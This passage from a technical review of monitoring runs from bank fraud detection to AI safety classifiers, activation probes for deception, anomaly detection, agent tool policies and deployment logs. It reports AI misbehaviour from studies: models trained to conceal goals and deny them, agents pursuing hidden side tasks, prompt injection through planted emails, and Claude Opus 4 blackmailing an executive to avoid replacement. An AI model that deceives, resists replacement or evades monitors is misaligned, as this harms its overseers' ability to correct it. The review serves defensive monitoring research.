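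The most useful signals depend on the kind of scam. In some scams, the customer means to pay a real person or company, but a criminal diverts the money. For example, a home buyer may receive an email with false account details for their lawyer. Banks can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. Diverted payments fell from over half of authorized scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, and UK Finance partly credits the industry's prevention work for the fall.

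Name checks do little to stop fraud when the customer intends to pay the criminal, as in a fake investment or an online sale of goods that never arrive. Losses from these scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. UK Finance (2026) reports that purchase scams made up 71% of all authorized cases and cost victims £118.1 million, or roughly £670 each. A payment of that size is hard to distinguish from ordinary shopping.

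Investment scams cost victims more in total and can also corrupt the baseline. UK Finance notes that they often begin with small payments, which makes later, larger ones harder to detect. If a customer sends a fake broker £100, then £200, £400 and £800 over several months, the broker becomes a familiar recipient and rising payments become part of the customer's normal pattern, so a later payment of £5,000 looks less unusual.

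More history from the same account won't solve this, so banks look for context elsewhere. The receiving bank may notice that an account gets money from many strangers and passes it on immediately. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that since October 2024, UK rules have required payment firms to reimburse eligible victims and made sending and receiving firms share liability. This gives the receiving firm a reason to investigate its own customers.

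Mobile networks also send banks information in real time through a scheme called Scams Signal. This information could reveal, for instance, that a customer is on a long call while making a transfer. Companies that sell behavioral monitoring say in UK Finance's report that small changes in how people use their accounts can expose fraud even when the credentials are valid. These companies have a commercial interest in this claim, and the report gives no detection or false alarm rates for their tools.

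Bank staff can also talk to the customer. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to a branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van, which the customers' payment records would not have shown. A staff member called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud. The program behind this response prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025, according to UK Finance, but that total doesn't measure how many honest payments staff interrupted or how many scams they missed.

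It is unclear how much the new liability rules have reduced scams. An independent review published by the UK's payments regulator in July 2026 found that the rules had lowered losses in their first year, while UK Finance recorded a rise. Both could be right, because UK Finance also counts international payments and larger companies, which the reimbursement scheme doesn't cover.

### Accounts without a history

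A new account has no spending pattern to compare a purchase with, and even an established card may have little recent activity. In the Belgian data, which covered only online purchases, 52% of transactions came from cards with no other purchase in the previous week, and 89% from cards with none in the previous hour. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.971 on the 89%. This is encouraging for detecting the first purchase in a burst of fraud, but most of these cards were probably not new, and the model could still use their longer history.

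A fraud score can also treat missing history as good history. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues give a suspicion score of zero to any card or merchant that hasn't appeared in the network during the period, so a new merchant gets the same score as one with no connection to fraud. For spending history, they added separate features that mark a first purchase, which lets the model distinguish "no payments" from "small payments." A similar marker for new merchants would be sensible.

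A bank can also use other accounts as a baseline. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, match each account with a group of accounts that have behaved similarly, then flag the account if its behavior departs sharply from the group's. This should help when everyone's behavior changes at once, as before Christmas, because the peers' spending rises too. But the method chooses peers by past behavior, so it can't choose them for an account with no history. The bank would have to choose the first peers by other facts, such as the customer's age or type of account, and switch to behavioral peers later.

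Borrowed baselines are weakest when a criminal opened the account, because all of its activity is the criminal's and later fraud may fit the account's pattern perfectly. The bank then has to rely on identity checks when the account opens and on links to other accounts, such as a shared phone number or address. In 2025, UK Finance recorded 103,171 cases in which criminals used stolen personal information to open or take over card accounts.

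### Waiting for the labels

A detector learns from payments labeled as fraudulent or honest. In the Belgian data, the company had labels at once for payments that its real-time check rejected, but other labels could take a week or two. The delay affects network scores because only confirmed frauds create suspicion. If thieves start using card numbers from a hacked shop on Monday, the shop may keep a clean score until customers read their statements. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues also recalculate the scores only at midnight, so even an immediate report has no effect until the next day.

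Fraud reports can't always be matched to the right transaction. BBVA's reports didn't include transaction numbers, so Wedge and colleagues matched them by card, date and amount. They found 111,897 of the 122,913 payments reported as fraudulent use of a card number. The other 9% could have remained in the data labeled as legitimate.

The delay is longest for authorized scams. Victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realize they have been scammed, and UK Finance believes that many of the cases it recorded in 2025 began well before that year. Until those victims came forward, any detector trained on their banks' records would have learned to treat their payments as legitimate.

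## Prompt classifiers and activation probes in language models

A *prompt classifier* reads a request and estimates the probability that it belongs to a forbidden category, such as help with a chemical weapon. It learns from examples of such requests. AI companies can have a language model write these examples, whereas fraud detectors learn from payments that customers report, sometimes years late. A probe can estimate the same probability from the activations of the model handling the request.

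### Classifiers that read the text

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system with two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's response as it was generated. Anthropic trained both on synthetic data based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. To forbid something new, the company can change the constitution and generate new training data.

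A response can look harmless by itself but be harmful as an answer to a particular prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore switched to an *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the prompt. This increased compute by half, so they put a monitor that uses less compute in front of it.

In the final version, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

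z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic tested this system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores requests without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false alarm rate would be about 0.05%. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

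Anthropic looked for misses by recruiting people to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts |
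|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is large, although newer models and more efficient software account for part of it. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%. One serious jailbreak is too few to rank the systems. If the final system were no stronger than the oldest one, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

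### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token t, it computes thousands of activations, written here as a list h_t. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

s_t = w · h_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_t))

The monitor raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 1.5, 0.5 and 2. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and b = −2, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would not raise an alarm for this token.

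Engineers train the probe by running labeled examples through the model, saving its activations and adjusting w and b until the probe's predictions fit the labels. The model does not change. The labels usually describe a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. If two exchanges have the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for the opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

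Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the highest-scoring tokens most heavily in training. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty. They also average scores over 16 tokens at a time so one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

An activation probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. A probe that reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the model can access its activations, and they have to train a new probe for each new model.

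A good enough text classifier could match any probe of activations computed from the same text, by the data processing inequality. In practice, the two seem to make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone.

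### Long prompts and long conversations

A monitor has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), compares ways to do this for probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The simplest method is to average the scores. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −2, because the harmful passage barely changes the average. Taking the highest score instead gives 4 in both cases, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a high score by chance.

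Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe has learned to treat as important. They trained the probes below without any long prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code. The harmless test prompts had an average length of over 900,000 tokens. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompt.

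| Monitor | Recall: short attacks | Recall: long attacks | Recall: attacks over several turns | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 86% | 1% | 37% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores | 90% | 100% | 79% | 1.1% | 82% |
| Highest ten-token average | 91% | 97% | 74% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 94% | 86% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

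The first two probes seem to work on short prompts, but on long prompts one misses nearly every attack and the other flags most harmless prompts. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed these failures. The ten-token average largely fixes them. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times as much compute.

Conversations that become malicious over several turns remain harder to detect. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of them, even though its training data included such conversations.

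The probes built by Kramár and colleagues cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models. Kramár and colleagues also describe them as performing better, but the overall error score was 2.0% for Flash and 2.6% for the chosen probe, with wide error bars. This score penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The lowest error came from using both, with the probe handling the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Flash.

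Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini products, but the rates above come from test sets, not live traffic. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to a defense.

### Probes for deception

A misuse classifier screens for topics that a company can list in advance. Some researchers hope to use probes to detect when the model itself is lying, which is harder.

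Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, built an influential probe of this kind in 2025. Apollo trained it on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The probe's score for a response is the average of its scores for the response's tokens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on new kinds of deception.

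Apollo reported a recall of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, recall on a role-playing test fell to 73.2%.

It is also unclear which examples count as lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum. If a prompt tells a model to play a dishonest character, the model may only be acting, and some prompts may change what the model treats as true. A probe can do well on all these examples without being tested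 on the calculated deception that worries researchers.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training 13 models to hide something and checking the reasoning the models wrote before they answered. One model had learned to assume its user was female. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning mentioned both the belief and the plan to deny it.

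Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. Apollo's method had a median of 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

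Training can even invert a probe's scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that had not targeted the probe. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank truth and falsehood the wrong way round. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero, while probes also trained on deceptive answers reached 1.000. The activations still contained the information needed to separate truth from falsehood, but training only on compliant answers had produced probes that ranked them in reverse.

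### A larger deception dataset

More varied training data seems to help probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 labeled transcripts. About half contain a false statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript. They trained linear probes and more complex ones that combine activations from many tokens and layers.

These probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, the monitor added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer for the agent. Its score was the difference between the probe's reading after "No" and after "Yes", which cancels out features of the conversation that affect both readings equally.

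The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, one probe's recall on steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model used as a text monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for this false alarm rate on the test data, so the recall figures are somewhat optimistic.

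The probes also had an advantage in this comparison. The text monitors could not read the agent's system prompt or reasoning, but the activations that the probes read could reflect both, including the instruction to carry out the side task. Counting the steps before the side task began as harmless reduces this advantage, because the agent already had the instruction during those steps. The results still don't show how well the probes would work on an agent that came up with a bad plan by itself.

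Another test used lies that no reader could detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had a particular hidden goal and collected the denials. The same denial was true for one model and false for another. For five of eight models, the probes distinguished true from false denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The lowest AUROC was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at math, which may not have believed it had this goal.

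Seven of these models came from Cooney and colleagues, and part of the large apparent improvement on near-chance detection comes from the choice of measure. Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the trained models at a fixed threshold, but an AUROC of 0.75. A much simpler method did about as well as the new probes. It compares how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it was truthful, and had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe.

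The eighth model had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt identified the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt identified a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal with free users. Someone who tested only the free version before release would have missed the goal.

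### From a good score to a useful alarm

As with the card-fraud scores, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because an operator has to choose one threshold. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced almost 20%.

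Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion, but the same problem appears elsewhere. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the agent runs containing them at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read a small model's activations as that model processed transcripts from Gemini, so the probe could detect only what the transcripts revealed to the small model.

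False alarms also accumulate as an agent works. If each step of a harmless task has a probability p of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for a ten-step task and 64% for a twenty-step task. Real steps are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower, but an operator who wants to interrupt only 5% of tasks still can't allow a 5% false alarm rate per step. The operator has to set the threshold using whole tasks, and Gao calculates that this requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident of staying within the limit.

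### Anomaly detection without examples of failure

All the monitors so far learn from examples of what they should catch, but *mechanistic anomaly detection* needs only examples of acceptable behavior. Like the input monitors for vehicles, it uses a description of what is normal. Engineers fit this description to a language model's internal activity, recorded while the model does trusted work.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea at EleutherAI. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from a second group. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish correct reasoning from the shortcut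 on harder questions with new names.

Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean a recall of about 19% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79 for detectors that could also use the unlabeled test cases, but an operator would have such cases only after the new behavior had begun.

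The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. Averaged across all detectors, the AUROC on each arithmetic task was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, no better than chance, even though both models had learned the faulty shortcut. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

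It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. In an earlier version of the test, each group had only one name, and detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors could recognize the name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that performance depended largely on how far apart the model's average activations were for the two groups. A detector that relies on this distance could miss a bad shortcut that leaves the activations nearly unchanged.

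More elaborate methods have not solved the problem. EleutherAI's researchers also tried to detect when a network was reasoning differently by estimating how changes to parts of it would affect its answers. Their *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently did better than methods that look only at activations, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Scoring whole batches of cases worked better than scoring one case at a time. Batch scores might help an operator notice that a model's behavior has changed, but they are less useful for blocking a particular action.

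### Permission and accumulated harm

As with the network scan, a classifier or probe can't establish that a request is authorized if the text contains no reliable evidence of permission. The monitors in Kramár and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged harmless questions about security more often than ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the security questions and 0.3% of the ordinary prompts, while the chosen probe flagged 7% and 0.7%. Better training could reduce some of these errors.

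Biology presents a similar difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model and sent them to a less capable one instead. It expected many false alarms, as flagging every network scan would produce, but considered the possible harm from misuse too great.

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards depend partly on who the user is. Its classifiers block prohibited activity in real time for general users, while security evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards.

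Exemptions like this can also fail, and a classifier's measured recall does not account for exchanges that never reach it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people used these platforms to rate or talk to models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

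Harm can also build up over several requests. One person might ask an agent to list the machines on a network, later ask which software versions have known flaws, and on another day ask for a program that tests for one of those flaws. Each request is normal work for an administrator. A classifier or probe can process all three together if they come in the same conversation, though the results for multi-turn attacks suggest that it will often miss the pattern. If they come in separate conversations, it processes only one at a time, and only a monitor that follows the account across sessions could connect them.

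## Deployment records of language models and agents

An operator can use account records to link requests from separate conversations, much as banks use them to aggregate transactions. AI providers have plenty of data for this, but much of it suits billing and debugging better than detecting misbehavior.

### What the logs contain

An open-source project called OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for telemetry, so that different monitoring tools can read the same records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers programs that call a language model and agents that run tools. Each call produces a *span*, which is a record of one operation. When a coding agent scans a network, the spans for the model call and the tool call can contain these fields:

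| Field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and name of the tool | Yes |
| Model and number of tokens | Yes |
| Error type | Yes, if the call failed |
| Conversation identifier | When available |
| User's request and the system's instructions | No |
| Scanning command and addresses | No |
| List of open ports that came back | No |

OpenTelemetry leaves out the content of inputs and outputs by default because it is often sensitive and bulky. For live systems, it recommends storing this content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span. An operator who keeps the default will have plenty of context but almost no input or output.

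The default fields can still support a baseline monitor, for example one that raises an alarm when an agent uses a scanner for the first time. Error codes may help too. If 36 of 40 scans time out, the agent may be guessing at addresses. But a new firewall rule could produce the same errors, and the engineer can't rule that out without the scanned addresses.

The biggest gap in these records is information about the user. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the available fields, has identifiers for the agent, its version, the conversation and the workflow, but no field for the type of user or what that user is allowed to do. An operator has to get this from the account database, which works only if the log and the database share an identifier. Without one, a provider could, for example, have a record of every scan and a full list of vetted testers but be unable to tell which scans the testers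 ran.

### What teams record in practice

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked 37 practitioners in seven focus groups what monitoring data they actually collect, which a standard format doesn't show. The participants worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, mostly with conventional models that score or rank, so the results may not apply to language models.

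Six of the seven groups tracked statistics about their models' predictions, and five tracked statistics about the inputs. Only three groups divided their data by outside facts such as a customer's country or device. No group used in production the more elaborate methods researchers have proposed for recording outside events. When a metric moved unexpectedly, engineers often asked a business analyst whether a sales campaign or a holiday could explain it.

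Dividing data by context helped one team find a fault. After its model's predictions shifted, the team compared groups of customers. Some groups had more false positives and others more false negatives, but every group had changed. An outside event would probably have affected only some groups, so a fault in the system itself was more likely. The cause was an outage in a service that supplied the model's data.

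The same team also stored every version of its configuration, but it didn't connect these records to its alarms or automatically compare the date of a configuration change with the date of a sudden shift in the data. One configuration error took the team about two weeks to trace. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a new tool connection recorded in one system and a jump in failed calls recorded in another, with nobody checking the two together.

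These are accounts of what people remember doing. Leest and colleagues did not inspect the teams' dashboards or alerts.

### Deployment setting

The deployment setting is where and how a model runs, for example in a public chat product, a customer's own software or a sealed test environment. It is a natural limit on what a model should connect to, because some settings should never have certain connections.

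Engineers have to choose a record that shows the condition they want to monitor. OpenTelemetry's server address field, for example, refers to the server that runs the AI model. In Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, that address could have been the same whether or not the test environment had internet access. To detect that access, a monitor would have needed the network's log of outgoing connections, or the result of a test connection to an outside machine, which should have failed.

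The amount of evidence available also depends on whether the system is live. OpenTelemetry considers recording full content in spans a good fit for systems that have not yet gone live, where there is less traffic and fewer privacy rules apply. Engineers can therefore end up with less detailed records of the live system, where mistakes do real damage, than of tests.

### User type: stated, predicted or verified

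A provider can ask who a user is, infer it from behavior, or check it against evidence, and ChatGPT's age controls do all three. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether an account's owner is under 18. Its signals include the owner's stated age, the account's age, the times of day when the owner is active, and usage patterns over time. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move an existing account into the version for teenagers, and an adult can reverse this by verifying their age.

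This prediction determines which rules apply to later conversations, much as a customer's industry determines how many scans are normal. It doesn't raise an alarm about anything the user has done, but errors in a predicted context variable affect every monitor that relies on it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and a predictor flags 90 of these and 5% of the adults. A third of the 135 flagged accounts would belong to adults.

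Verification is more reliable but takes effort, so providers tend to reserve it for cases where the added reliability matters a lot. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI added several tiers in April to its vetted-access program for security work. Higher tiers required more verification and unlocked more capable tools, and the top tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, admitting only about 40 organizations.

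Safeguards still apply to vetted accounts but treat their requests differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* states that classifiers are less likely to refuse vetted defenders' requests to analyze malware or look for vulnerabilities, but still block credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems. OpenAI also requires defenders with increased access to use phishing-resistant account security, which makes vetted accounts harder to hijack.

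Vetting a defender doesn't show who owns the machine they want to test. To block attacks on third parties, the system must either have a record of the client's networks or rely on what the user writes.

### Tools and policies for a single task

An operator can limit an agent by listing the tools it may use. This is easy for an agent with one job but harder for a general assistant. The assistant needs a payment tool when the user asks it to refund a customer, but the same tool is dangerous when the user asks it to summarize the inbox and one of the emails contains hidden instructions to send money.

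*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed writing a new policy for every task. A language model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and some "trusted context", which in the prototype includes email addresses, file names and the date. It then writes a rule for each command, with conditions and a reason that a person can check. Ordinary software enforces the rules. The model that writes the policy never reads the contents of emails or files, so instructions hidden in them can't change the policy.

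In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send a message only if it is from Alice, goes to a work.com address and has "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. The recipient rule, as printed, mistakenly accepts any address that contains "@work.com", so the software would consistently allow messages to outside addresses such as bob@work.com.example.net.

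Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the idea on 20 office tasks and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Written for each task | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 |

Another test used a planted email that asked for all messages about urgent security problems to be sent to a particular address. With no policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. The per-task policies blocked forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That exception is sensible, but an attacker would target it. One planted email is too little evidence to estimate how often the method would work.

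A policy that checks each command separately can't express a rule such as "send refunds only to people who paid last week", because nobody knows who paid until the agent looks up the transactions. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Tsai and Bagdasarian, lets the rules depend on earlier steps. For a refund, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then send a payment using only a sender and an amount from that list. A similar policy for network scans could require the agent to read the company's register of networks and then scan only the addresses in it.

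To test these policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether each policy allowed any series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared the policies with a simple list of permitted tools, also written for each task.

| Test | Attacks | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks, four models) | 949 per model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
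| Toolathlon (long tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The tool list did badly on the long tasks because the attacks used tools that the tasks needed anyway. For example, an agent that summarizes job interviews has to write a file, and the attacker wants that file to recommend a rejected candidate. No rule about tools or file names can stop this attack. Of the attacks that got past the policies with memory on the long tasks, 84% depended on the meaning of text. These were counted as successes under the assumption that any language model reading untrusted text could be fooled. Real attacks would sometimes fail to fool the model, so 65% is a conservative estimate.

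The policies only slightly reduced how many runs agents completed. Across four models and 20 long tasks, agents finished 43 of 80 runs with the policies and 45 without them. The policies slowed agents down more. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, long tasks took an average of 679 seconds instead of 548.

A blocked call is poor evidence of misbehavior, however. In the 108 long tasks without an attacker, the policies blocked 233 calls, or about two per task. Blocking these calls did little harm, since the agent usually found an acceptable alternative on its next try, but sending every blocked call to a security engineer would create far too many false alarms.

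These policies also don't stop a user with bad intentions. If someone asks for a scan of a competitor's network, the policy will allow it, because the model wrote the policy from that request. Tiffany and colleagues leave harmful requests to other safeguards, such as prompt classifiers.

### Task categories from conversations

An operator may know the task category without reading the conversation, for instance because the request came through a customer-support workflow. A general chat product has no such label, so the provider has to infer the task from the conversation.

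Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for grouping AI conversations by topic on a large scale. A language model first summarizes the task in each conversation. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. Finally, a model names the groups and arranges them into broader categories. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time.

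Because Clio takes its categories from the text of conversations, they can't contain more information about a single conversation than its text does. If a user disguises an attack as homework, the conversation may end up in the homework category. The categories are useful mainly because they let the provider compare large numbers of conversations.

Anthropic used groups of conversations to check its safety classifiers. It had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. In the groups where the two measures disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for an uncensored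 novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged 60% of conversations.

A classifier's overall false alarm rate would not have shown these differences. But Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, so any mistake that Claude and the classifiers shared would not appear as a disagreement. Clio also finds patterns across many conversations, which makes it a poor tool for finding a single extreme case.

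### Do models fail more often in some contexts?

Context is a better risk signal if the model fails more often in some contexts than in others. Several experiments have tested whether it does by keeping the task the same and changing the circumstances.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so the pieces' different wording was not the main cause. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then stick with their guesses.

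In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before each question. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the description described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no description.

The security company CrowdStrike (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write programs, sometimes adding details irrelevant to the code. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without these details and 27% of the time when told that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

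In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an agent at a fictional company could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written rather than assigning the belief at random, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

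An agent's design also affects how often attacks succeed. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested two designs against instructions hidden in the material that the agents handled, with 500 attacks on each of four models per design. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that decide on each step as they go and 79% of the time against agents that write a plan first.

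An operator can record only some of these circumstances:

| Circumstance | Difference in results | Available outside the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions spread over several turns | 39% lower performance | Partly: the log can count turns |
| Description of the user | 11% refusals, against 3.6% | Only if the account holds the same facts |
| Mention of Tibet | 27% vulnerable code, against 19% | No |
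| Model's belief that the situation is real | 55% blackmail, against 6.5% | No |
| Agent without a plan | 91% of attacks succeed, against 79% | Yes |

Failure rates do vary with context, but this helps context monitors less than it seems to. The largest difference depends on whether the model believes it is being tested, which an operator can learn only from the model's written reasoning or perhaps from its internals. The operator can record whether the situation is a test, but the model may believe otherwise. Even the number of turns is only a proxy for risk, because a long conversation may not raise the failure rate if it began with complete instructions.

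The other differences are mostly too small to justify an alarm. A monitor that flagged every program for Tibet would be wrong almost three times out of four. Such a difference would be more useful for deciding which programs need a closer security check.

The experiments on conversations, user descriptions, code and blackmail used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Believing that a situation is real does not reliably make a model more careful. In Anthropic's 2026 test, which partly follows up on the earlier work on such beliefs, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers made the setting look more real.

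### Adding up evidence

Even weak signals can become useful when a monitor combines them. The standard method is to start with the odds that an account is malicious and multiply them by a ratio for each new event:

odds after n events = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
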